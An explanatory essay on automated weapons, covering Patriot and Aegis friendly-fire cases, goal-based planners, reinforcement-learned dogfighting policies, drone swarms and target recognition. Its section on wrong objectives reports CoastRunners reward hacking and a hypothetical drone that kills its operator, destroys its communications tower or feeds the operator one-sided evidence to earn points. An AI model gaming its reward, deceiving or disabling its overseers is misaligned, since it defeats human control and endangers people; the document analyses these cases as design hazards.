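On 2 April a unit on the road to Baghdad detected what looked like a ballistic missile. Patriot batteries usually spread out over an area, but these had lined up along the highway, and interference between two of their radars had probably created a false track. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, making the launchers ready was enough to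 start the engagement, and the first available launcher fired.

Two missiles flew to the place where the radar had located the target and switched on their own seekers. No ballistic missile was there, but a US Navy F/A-18 was nearby. The missiles homed on it and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

White's IFF was working and the Patriot radar correctly showed the jet as an aircraft, but neither protected it, because the computer had applied its rules to the false track and the missiles' seekers then found the jet on their own. Standby, the new precaution, was meant to give commanders a second look. It failed because the system was also in automatic mode, an older setting meant to save time, so an order to prepare became an order to fire. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist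 who led the Army's study of how crews had used Patriot, thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind Patriot's friendly-fire incidents, which also included an American F-16's attack on a Patriot radar:

- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The services had known of the problem. In November 2001 the Pentagon ordered stronger Mode 4 procedures, which led to the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual approved three months before the invasion.
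- The various air defence systems did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but in thirty days of war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

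At that ratio, even an IFF system that got no reply from only 2% of friendly flights would leave about 80 silent friendly flights for each enemy missile. The task force called for more operator control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused any damage or loss of life.

### Broad rules or unprepared crews?

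One explanation of the Patriot shootdowns is that the rules were too broad for the war. The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for this, because the Patriot crew followed their procedures and the computer applied its criteria as written, yet they still shot down a friendly aircraft. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but according to Scharre nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

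Patriot's automatic mode had a similar origin. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected on a missile's path there would have been an enemy warhead, but Patriot worked in lower, more crowded air. Hawley's early studies found that the logic could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably enough for use against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance was to leave automatic mode off. Crews began to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

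A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile would have spared more aircraft, but it would also have let through any missile with an unexpected profile, endangering the crew who rely on the definition, because they are at the target. It would not have saved White either, because the false track had been classified as a ballistic missile.

Hawley puts more weight on training and organisation. After 1991 the Army reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews. It taught them routine drills and expected them to trust the system without question. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew has to press the button. The British board's findings support part of this. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to recognise generic threats, react quickly and trust the system, but their training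 had not focused on identifying false alarms. Better training might have led them to use more of the minute they had. It would not have given them the missing IFF reply or a view of the wider airspace, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

Aegis can help test Hawley's explanation because it is also rule-based, but its crews train harder and use it every day. On 3 July 1988 an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a gun battle with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner. The crew had confused it with an Iranian F-14 that had taken off from the same airport at about the same time, and the captain decided to fire. Scharre argues that Aegis would not have fired under well-written doctrine, since the airliner was on a normal commercial route and its IFF was transmitting.

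The Navy overhauled its training and procedures, and Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened in the nearly thirty years since. That record supports Hawley's explanation only moderately, because the two services differed in their rules as well as their training. Aegis crews write rules for their own missions, while Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes and rules that designers had written years earlier. An Aegis ship that sails for months with its doctrine switched off also has far fewer chances to make an automatic mistake than a Patriot battery under thousands of friendly flights.

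On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, after an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. After the first report of the engagement, the strike group's battle watch captain let almost five minutes pass without ordering a ceasefire.

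Navy investigators blamed the ship's captain for the decision to fire and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cited too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and sailors' failure to challenge mistakes forcefully. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

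The IFF system and Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been breaking down for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. Because other ships had the same fault, it cannot by itself explain why this one fired, which strengthens the case that preparation matters. The incident also shows that ships do not automatically meet the high standard Scharre saw at the training centre.

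Better rules would probably have saved the airliner in 1988, because the crew overlooked available information that should have stopped the shot. They would have helped the Super Hornets less, because an automatic rule that depended on the same faulty IFF would also have had no friendly reply to act on. By the time the Navy published its findings, it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had begun fifteen initiatives to improve training.

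## How does a weapon pursue a goal?

A ship's officers can write rules for a few kinds of threat, but nobody could write a rule for every junction, cyclist and parked van between a passenger's home and the airport. Scharre uses this problem to explain why a self-driving car needs a goal. On a closed track with no other traffic, programmers could decide in advance when the car goes, stops and turns. But on a public road, the passenger can't know where the traffic will be, when the lights will change or what pedestrians will do.

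Designers of a goal-oriented system describe which results are good, such as arriving without an accident, and let the system choose its response instead of specifying one for each kind of situation. The system can then compare its options even in a situation that nobody foresaw, provided that its software can represent that situation. The drawback is that it may find a response that the designers didn't expect.

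### Reflexes and deliberation

Boulanin sorts control systems using categories from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook calls anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them an agent, and distinguishes these types:

- A simple reflex agent applies if–then rules to what its sensors detect at that moment. A landmine that detonates under a certain weight is one.
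- A model-based reflex agent also keeps a model of things it can't currently sense, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's map of the floor, but it still follows fixed rules.
- A goal-based agent uses its model to predict where its actions would lead, and searches for actions that reach the goal.
- A utility-based agent also has numbers for how good each outcome is, so it can prefer a quick route to a slow one when both reach the destination.

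Boulanin calls both kinds of reflex agent reactive, and calls goal-based and utility-based agents deliberative. A deliberative system needs a model of the world, a way of searching through possible actions, and a value function, which gives each outcome a number. For a robot that has to pick up an object, the value function could be as simple as 1 if the robot ends up holding the object, 0.5 if it lifts the object and then drops it, and 0 otherwise.

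Boulanin's military example is the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile for targets beyond the pilot's sight. Its control system combines sensor data with a model and value function to find the quickest and most energy-efficient approach, then tracks the target until it can attack. The Meteor is therefore goal-oriented even though, like other homing munitions, it does not choose its target.

### Planning a route

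A planner predicts the possible results of each action and picks the action with the highest expected value. If *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the value of that outcome, then

expected value of *a* = the sum, over all outcomes *s*, of *P*(*s* | *a*) × *V*(*s*).

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must reach a point behind enemy lines and can take any of three routes. Its designers value arrival at 100 points and loss of the aircraft at 0, and they deduct 0.1 points for each kilometre of the route. For simplicity, they deduct points for the full distance even if the aircraft never arrives. The direct route is 100 km long and has a 20% chance of loss, so its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 70. The last two columns of the table show the effect of changing one of the designers' numbers.

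| Route | Length | Chance of loss | Expected value | If each km costs 0.3 points | If a lost aircraft costs 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 km | 20% | 70 | 50 | −10 |
| Coastal | 160 km | 5% | 79 | 47 | 59 |
| Northern | 300 km | 1% | 69 | 9 | 65 |

With the original numbers, the planner selects the coastal route. A commander can change the route without writing a new rule. If time is short, the commander can raise the penalty for distance, and the planner switches to the direct route. If aircraft are scarce, the commander can raise the penalty for losing one, and the planner switches to the northern route.

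Suppose the original numbers apply and the aircraft detects a new radar on the coast, which raises the danger there to 25%. The coastal route falls to 59 points and the planner takes the direct route, although no designer considered a radar in that place. But the direct route beats the northern one by only one point. If the software put the danger on the direct route at 22% instead of 20%, that route would be worth 68 points and the aircraft would take the northern route, which is three times as long. Someone who knew the objective perfectly could still predict the wrong route if they didn't know the aircraft's latest estimates of danger.

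Most missions involve a series of decisions, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with each one. Five possible manoeuvres at each of ten steps give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 plans. Planning software therefore examines only some of them, and some programs use random choices to narrow the search. Boulanin notes that a system using random choices can behave differently when given identical inputs, so engineers rarely use these methods in weapons or aircraft controls.

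### Learning from rewards

A planner compares its options during the mission. Designers can instead do most of this work beforehand by training a policy, a function that turns a description of the situation into an action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Over an exercise of *T* steps, it looks for the policy that maximises

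E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ + … + *r*_T],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and E means the average over the situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

Once trained, the policy may only have to calculate an action from the current readings, without predicting anything. It then runs much like a reflex agent, but its training makes it behave as if it were pursuing a goal, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of Boulanin's division. If a commander changes the penalty for losing an aircraft, the route planner applies the new penalty at its next decision, but a learned policy usually has to be trained again because the penalty is built into its training.

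In 2020 DARPA tested this approach in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry. The program set the simulated aircraft's throttle and control surfaces fifty times a second. It damaged an opponent by keeping that aircraft within a narrow cone in front of its own nose, at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, or 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet. An aircraft that descended below 1,000 feet lost.

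The program would have learned very little from a reward for damage alone, because early in training it would rarely have gotten an opponent into the cone. So the engineers added smaller rewards and penalties, partly on the advice of fighter pilots, and trained three policies with different mixtures of them. One policy earned rewards for getting behind the opponent and learned to hold that position. The other two earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any side and learned to attack from all directions, including head-on. The engineers had not written a rule for head-on attacks, but the reward did not discourage such attacks.

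A fourth policy chose among these three ten times a second. All three had already learned to stay above the minimum height, but the engineers also penalized the fourth for low flight. Without that penalty, the fourth policy might have learned to switch among the others in ways that took the aircraft too low.

Each of the three basic policies took up to a month to train. The program began with easy opponents and moved on to harder ones, including earlier versions of itself. It beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and finished second in the tournament. But the simulator supplied the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, which no real sensor can do. The same network also gave outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors, and over a fight these differences could turn a win into a loss, so the engineers cut off the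 later decimal places.

### Machine learning without a goal

Machine learning and goal pursuit often appear together, but a weapon can have either without the other. Suppose a weapon carries a camera and a trained image recogniser, as some drones used in Ukraine do. It attacks if the recogniser's score for "tank" is at least 0.9 and the object is inside a marked area. Although the scoring is learned, the weapon is rule-based, because two fixed conditions determine whether it attacks. It doesn't compare attacking with waiting, or fly round to get a better view.

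Rewarding correct labels in training did not give the recogniser a goal, because each label was scored separately and had no effect on the next picture. The dogfighting policies earned rewards over a whole sequence of their own actions, so they could learn to give up a poor shot now for a better position later. The route planner has a goal but needs no machine learning, since programmers could write all its numbers by hand.

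A weapon's recogniser and planner also fail in different ways. The recogniser may mistake a bus for a tank, which better training pictures might correct. Even when everything is identified correctly, the planner can choose a terrible action because its designers gave it the wrong values.

### Sharing out targets in a swarm

Machines that share a goal must divide the tasks among themselves. At Camp Roberts in California, Scharre watched researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School fly ten drones against ten others, with simulated shooting. A person selected one of a few behaviours for the whole swarm, such as "attack" or "land", and pressed a button to start. Each drone then manoeuvred by itself into position to shoot an enemy. One round ended 7–4 and another 3–3. Because both sides had identical aircraft and software, they sometimes circled without either getting a kill.

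The program, Greedy Shooter, directed each drone to attack the nearest enemy regardless of what the others were doing, so in theory all ten could have chased the same enemy. The researchers also tried an auction, in which drones bid for targets and the highest bidder got each one. A small invented example shows how much the assignment of targets depends on the bids.

| | Distance to target 1 | Distance to target 2 |
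|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 km | 3 km |
| Drone B | 3 km | 9 km |

The greedy method sends both drones to target 1 and leaves target 2 alone. If the drones hold an auction and the nearest drone makes the highest bid, A wins target 1 and B must fly 9 km to target 2, for a total of 11 km. But if each drone bids the extra distance it would have to fly if it lost target 1, A bids 1 and B bids 6. B wins target 1, A goes to target 2, and they fly only 6 km in total. The auction's objective depends on how the designers define the bids. Here the bids measure only distance, so the result would be the same even if target 2 were a missile launcher about to fire and target 1 an empty truck.

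According to Scharre, the auction still worked when the swarm lost up to 90% of its communications, which would be valuable against an enemy who jams radio links. Supervising the swarm is harder. The supervisor can give the whole swarm a new order, but taking manual control of one drone in the middle of it could cause a collision, because nobody can keep track of all the others.

People can also choose the target and leave only the coordination to the machines. In a US Navy demonstration on the James River in 2014, a controller pointed out a suspicious vessel, and a group of uncrewed boats coordinated their own movements to intercept and surround it. The Navy told reporters that a person would always be in the loop for an actual attack, but acknowledged that the demonstration had not studied how this would work.

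Weapon developers have since taken up this kind of coordination. In May 2026 the Pentagon selected the American company Shield AI (2026) to put its Hivemind software on LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone meant for use in large numbers. In August Shield AI and Taiwan's state weapons institute announced that Hivemind had coordinated a wide-area search by three Taiwanese drones, far fewer than the twenty at Camp Roberts.

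### When the objective is wrong

Suppose the direct route in the planning example passes over a town, where a crash could kill dozens of people. The value function has no entry for people on the ground, so the planner, working as designed, would rate a crash there no worse than one in the desert.

A learned policy can exploit this kind of omission in ways its designers never thought of. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players usually try to finish the race quickly, but the researchers rewarded the program for its score, which it earned by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round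 the course. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

A more alarming story about a drone describes events that never happened. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade some strikes, the drone killed the operator. After training that penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower instead. News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken, and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run.

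The thought experiment's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If there are ten sites worth one point each and the operator vetoes four strikes, an obedient drone earns six points and one that stops its operator from vetoing strikes earns ten. To act on this, the drone would need a model or training in which attacking the operator stops the vetoes, and controls that allow such an attack. The designers could award points only for strikes the operator approves, so that a drone with no operator would earn nothing. But this would reward anything that led to more approvals, such as sending the operator only evidence in favour of a strike.

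### Limits outside the objective

Designers can also place some limits outside the objective. The Lockheed program had a penalty for flying low, but a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) described separate software that enforces limits whatever the pilot or flight program is trying to achieve. They tested it on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the Air Force has modified for experiments.

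The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, at that moment. Suppose the height limit is 1,000 metres and the aircraft is diving through 2,000 metres. If pulling out of the dive would take another 900 metres, the margin is 100 metres. While the margin is large, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As it shrinks, the software mixes in more of the escape manoeuvre, and at the limit it can override the pilot completely.

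In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its limits on height, location and g-forces, even when the human pilot tried to break them. The designers intend the software to supervise AI pilots as well. The Air Force has since used the X-62 to test updated safety constraints on another developer's AI agent, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

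This works well for limits that the software can calculate from the aircraft's own motion. To enforce a ban on flying below 1,000 metres, the software needs an altitude reading and a good model of the aircraft, but to enforce a ban on attacking civilians, it would have to recognise civilians, and the ban would fail whenever it failed to recognise them.

### From simulated dogfights to uncrewed fighters

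AI pilots moved from simulators to real aircraft within a few years of the AlphaDogfight Trials. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A in twelve tests against simulated opponents, both in dogfights and beyond visual range, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2023 they flew it in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, which DARPA described as the first tests of their kind. Edwards Air Force Base reported that these dogfights took place less than a year after the agents were first installed on the aircraft.

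These fights still left out much of what makes air combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that VISTA did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force made progress on sensors in April 2026, when an AI agent used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a real T-38 training jet. DefenseScoop reported that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Intercepting a training jet is still much easier than fighting an enemy who is trying to deceive the sensors.

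DARPA then moved from a single experimental aircraft to ordinary fighters. In July 2026 it announced that an AI agent was flying a standard-fleet F-16 fitted with a conversion kit (DARPA, 2026). A pilot on board monitors the agent and can switch back to manual control. The agency plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once and then move on to combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and how far people could trust it.

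The US Air Force and Navy are developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In a Navy test in December 2025, a simulated F/A-18 ordered two target drones controlled by Hivemind to defend certain patrol locations. The order gave the drones a goal and left them to work out how to fly to achieve it. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) reports that when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking".

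The Air Force buys this mission software separately from the aircraft so it can upgrade or replace one without the other. In February 2026 one of its prototypes, Anduril's YFQ-44A, switched between Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice software during a single flight and completed tasks with both, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* reported that the tests covered mission manoeuvres as well as basic flying. A rival prototype, the YFQ-42A, flew autonomously for four hours with software from Collins Aerospace.

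Shield AI's Hivemind software won a production contract in June. The company says Hivemind can find a way around obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions, unlike traditional autopilots, which follow preplanned routes. This fits the description of a goal-oriented system, but it is the company's own account. It doesn't show what values the software assigns to different outcomes, or how much of its behaviour comes from planning, learned policies or ordinary rules.

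Testing continued through the autumn. In October, Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reported that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. In November, Hivemind flew several of the uncrewed aircraft in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

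In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AMRAAM missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon remains exclusively with a human operator, and the aircraft then carries out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The width of those parameters determines whether the pilot or the software chooses the target. A pilot who approves one missile against one particular aircraft has chosen the target. If a pilot could instead approve fire at any hostile aircraft within 50 km for the next ten minutes, the software would choose the targets, and the YFQ-44A would be operating as an autonomous weapon.

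## How does the complexity of a task limit what machines can decide?

If a pilot let a YFQ-44A's software choose among all hostile aircraft within 50 km, the software would have to work out which aircraft were hostile. That might be easy over empty ocean in a major war, where nearly everything in the air could belong to the enemy. It would be much harder near a busy airport, where the same software would have to tell enemy fighters from airliners, medical flights and friendly jets.

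The complexity of a program does not show how hard its task is. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting policies were hard to train, but they never had to choose whom to fight because the simulator contained only one other aircraft. A landmine's program is extremely simple, but no program can tell soldiers from farmers by their weight.

Engineers can therefore make a machine more dependable by simplifying its task as well as by improving its program. Scharre's self-driving car could follow a script on a closed track, with hardly any sensors. If a cyclist enters the track, the script is no longer safe, even though the car and its route haven't changed, because the right moment to brake now depends on the cyclist. Driving on an open road involves many such dependencies.

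### What makes a task hard for a machine

A task's complexity depends mainly on how many variables matter, how well sensors can detect them, how much the setting varies, whether an opponent interferes, and whether anyone can measure the right answer.

Each extra variable multiplies the cases a program must handle, as officers find when they write rules for air defences. A worse problem arises when sensors can't detect a variable that matters. Suppose that 70% of radar echoes with a certain shape come from tanks and 30% from tractors. No program using only the echo can do better than to call every such object a tank, which will be wrong 30% of the time. To reduce that error, the weapon would need another sensor or a view from another angle.

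Variation matters because engineers can test a machine in only some of the places where people will use it. If a recogniser was trained on pictures of a desert in summer, those pictures may not have included snow or a tank parked in a barn.

Variation is more dangerous when an opponent can choose the conditions. Suppose a recogniser misses only 2% of tanks in tests, all of them with branches over the turret. An army that learns of this weakness can put branches on every tank, and the weapon could then miss far more than 2% of them. The test result might be a fair estimate of the miss rate in war if the only variation came from the weather, which the opponent doesn't control.

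Some tasks have no measurable right answer. Engineers can check whether a program correctly identified a tank by inspecting the object after a test, but they have no similar way to check whether an attack harmed too many civilians for the military advantage it brought. Without agreed answers, they can't score the program's decisions or give it correct examples to learn from.

### Two attempts to describe complexity

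Boulanin gives a similar list, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, and separates features of the task from features of the environment. A task is harder to program if its goal is vague, if nobody can quantify the result, if it requires a series of decisions, or if it involves other agents, especially people, whose behaviour is hard to model. An environment is harder if sensors can observe only part of it, if it is unfamiliar, cluttered or changing, if the same action doesn't always have the same effect, or if somebody in it is trying to defeat the machine.

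The tasks that are hard for machines are not always the ones people find hard. Boulanin cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers play draughts like an adult and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Steering is easier to automate in the air or under water than on land, because there are fewer obstacles there and engineers understand the physics well. On land, it is much easier to automate on a factory floor or a motorway than in a city centre, where something the designers' model leaves out will eventually happen.

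The American ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) tries to turn such factors into scores. Government engineers and contractors began work on it in 2003 under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe a machine by the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environments where it can perform them, and its independence from people. They argue that independence isn't enough because a washing machine needs no help during a wash but doesn't deserve a high rating for autonomy. They allow for combining the three scores into a single index but think this would probably oversimplify.

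One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of choices open to a robot by the number that are correct. In a flat, empty field, every direction is correct, so the ratio is 1. At a junction where only one of four roads leads to the destination, the ratio is 4. If no choice is correct, it is infinite. The ratio can be the same for a wide bridge and a narrow one, so a separate rating covers how hard it is to carry out a correct choice.

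This measure suits navigation better than targeting. Once a weapon has found an object, it can attack or hold fire. If only one of these is correct, the ratio is 2 whether the object is an enemy radar or a soldier with raised hands, although the correct choice is far harder to identify for the soldier. ALFUS has another measure for that difficulty, based on how many features the machine recognises and how accurately. But in 2007 several of the framework's scales were still undefined, and its definition of an unmanned system excluded missiles and rockets.

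Huang and colleagues' treatment of weak points is more useful for weapons. They usually average the scores for mission complexity, but they point out that a machine with poor perception can't support complex behaviour, so the lower score should count. A weapon that scores 9 out of 10 for manoeuvring and 2 for recognising targets averages 5.5, but a commander who gave it a task rated 5 would be relying on an ability it doesn't have. They also suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do. A commander can narrow that gap at once by choosing an easier mission, while building a better machine may take years.

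### Radars and ships

Common military targets vary in how hard they are for a machine to recognise, and a transmitting radar is one of the easier ones. It emits a strong signal whose frequency and timing help to identify its type, and few civilian objects emit anything similar. A radar-hunting munition such as the Israeli Harpy can therefore use a fairly simple recogniser, although the enemy can switch the radar off or set up a decoy.

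A warship is harder to identify because merchant ships also stand out from the water, and both move. The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which it deployed on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk.

The missile could fly well beyond the range of its own ship's sensors. To find distant targets, the Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders. According to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, this work cut the delay in passing on a sighting from several hours to usually less than one. The target would still have moved by the time the missile arrived, so the missile flew a search pattern and used its own radar to look for ships. It also had a receiver that could detect radar signals typical of the intended target,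 but this helped only if that ship was transmitting.

TASM flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, so it needed around half an hour to cover its effective range of 250 nautical miles. Suppose its target can sail in any direction at up to 30 knots. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the target may be anywhere within 5 nautical miles of that point, an area of 79 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes it may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles, an area of 707 square nautical miles, which is nine times as large.

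Now suppose that neutral ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 500 square nautical miles. The chance that at least one of them is in an area *A* is then

1 − e^(−*A*/500).

The last column of the table shows how often the missile would choose correctly if it found every ship in the area and attacked one at random.

| Time since last sighting | Area to search (square nautical miles) | Average number of neutral ships | Chance of at least one | Chance of choosing the target |
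|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79 | 0.2 | 15% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 707 | 1.4 | 76% | 54% |
| 60 minutes | 2,827 | 5.7 | Over 99% | 18% |

The missile's program is the same in every row. If the sighting is half an hour old at launch and the flight takes another half-hour, a task that would have been fairly safe at ten minutes now depends mostly on chance. A receiver that picked up the target's radar would improve the odds, while a busy shipping lane would make them worse.

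Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, described the same problem to Scharre. Officers were not confident about how the situation would change between launch and arrival, and the missile could not accurately tell enemy ships from merchant vessels. They might have accepted the risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in anything less they were unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Cost also discouraged its use, since a missile that found nothing would be lost, and the ship might need it the next day.

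Naval Gazing reports that in one 1980s simulation, 17 of 139 missiles hit their intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships. The other 61 (44%) hit none of these. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target. These figures come from a secondary history, so they are only a rough guide, but they help to explain why people disagreed about the weapon. About half the missiles hit an enemy ship, which a fleet fighting for survival might consider a good result, but in a limited conflict, hitting one neutral ship for about every nine enemy ships could be a disaster.

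The Navy never fired TASM in combat. It removed the missiles from its warships in 1994 and later converted them, according to the think tank CSIS. By contrast, American and British vessels fired 802 land-attack Tomahawks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The two missiles have much in common, but a headquarters or a power station can't move during the flight, and a person has already chosen it as the target.

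Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, and McGrath chose a data link, which would let the crew send new information during the flight. In the hypothetical example, an update ten minutes before arrival would shrink the search area from 707 square nautical miles to 79. The smaller area would make the missile's task easier, so it would not need better judgement. But the update depends on the link, which an enemy with good jamming equipment may cut when it is most needed.

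### Tanks that transmit nothing

A tank is even harder for a weapon to identify, because it doesn't have to transmit anything and the land around it is full of trees, buildings, lorries and wrecks. In the 1990s the US Air Force nevertheless tried to develop a small munition that would find and attack tanks by itself, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)* (1998), a call for proposals, set the aim of searching a broad area and destroying "the entire spectrum of ground mobile targets" in relevant weather and terrain.

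LOCAAS carried a laser radar and target recognition software, and could loiter at about 230 metres over an area that people had chosen in advance, according to *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that an unpowered version selected a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets in an early test. The company said the weapon would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. In a later test, with an operator in the loop, LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and used its laser radar to search for, identify and report targets, according to the company's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

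These were real achievements, but an array of targets on a test range is more like the closed track than the open road. Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* lists the programme as cancelled, and Scharre notes that the munition never entered service. The cancellation alone doesn't show that the recogniser failed, since weapon programmes end for many reasons.

### Recognition in unfamiliar places

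In 2017 Boulanin reported that the performance of automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, deteriorated rapidly in clutter and bad weather. Neural networks have improved greatly since then, but *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, still lists coping with unseen conditions, clutter and jamming among the requirements for a good system. Recent tests show that recognition in difficult conditions remains a problem.

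Many target-recognition systems use synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground at night and through cloud. Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR, a standard collection of these images that shows ten types of military vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blanked out the middle of each image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The backgrounds in the training and test images were so alike that the network could learn which ground went with which vehicle.

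Shaya then used a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. The network trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and was tested on images from a factory, a city and woodland. The table gives the share of vehicles it named correctly; guessing among all 40 types would give 2.5%.

| What the network saw | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
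| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and the ground next to it | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding most of the background raised accuracy in new scenes by eight points, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But it explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy, because accuracy stayed below a third even when the images showed little except the vehicle. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, classified 16.8% of the whole images correctly in new scenes.

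Accuracy also depended on the angle at which the radar looked down. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training images was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding more training angles didn't help unless one of them was closer to the test angle.

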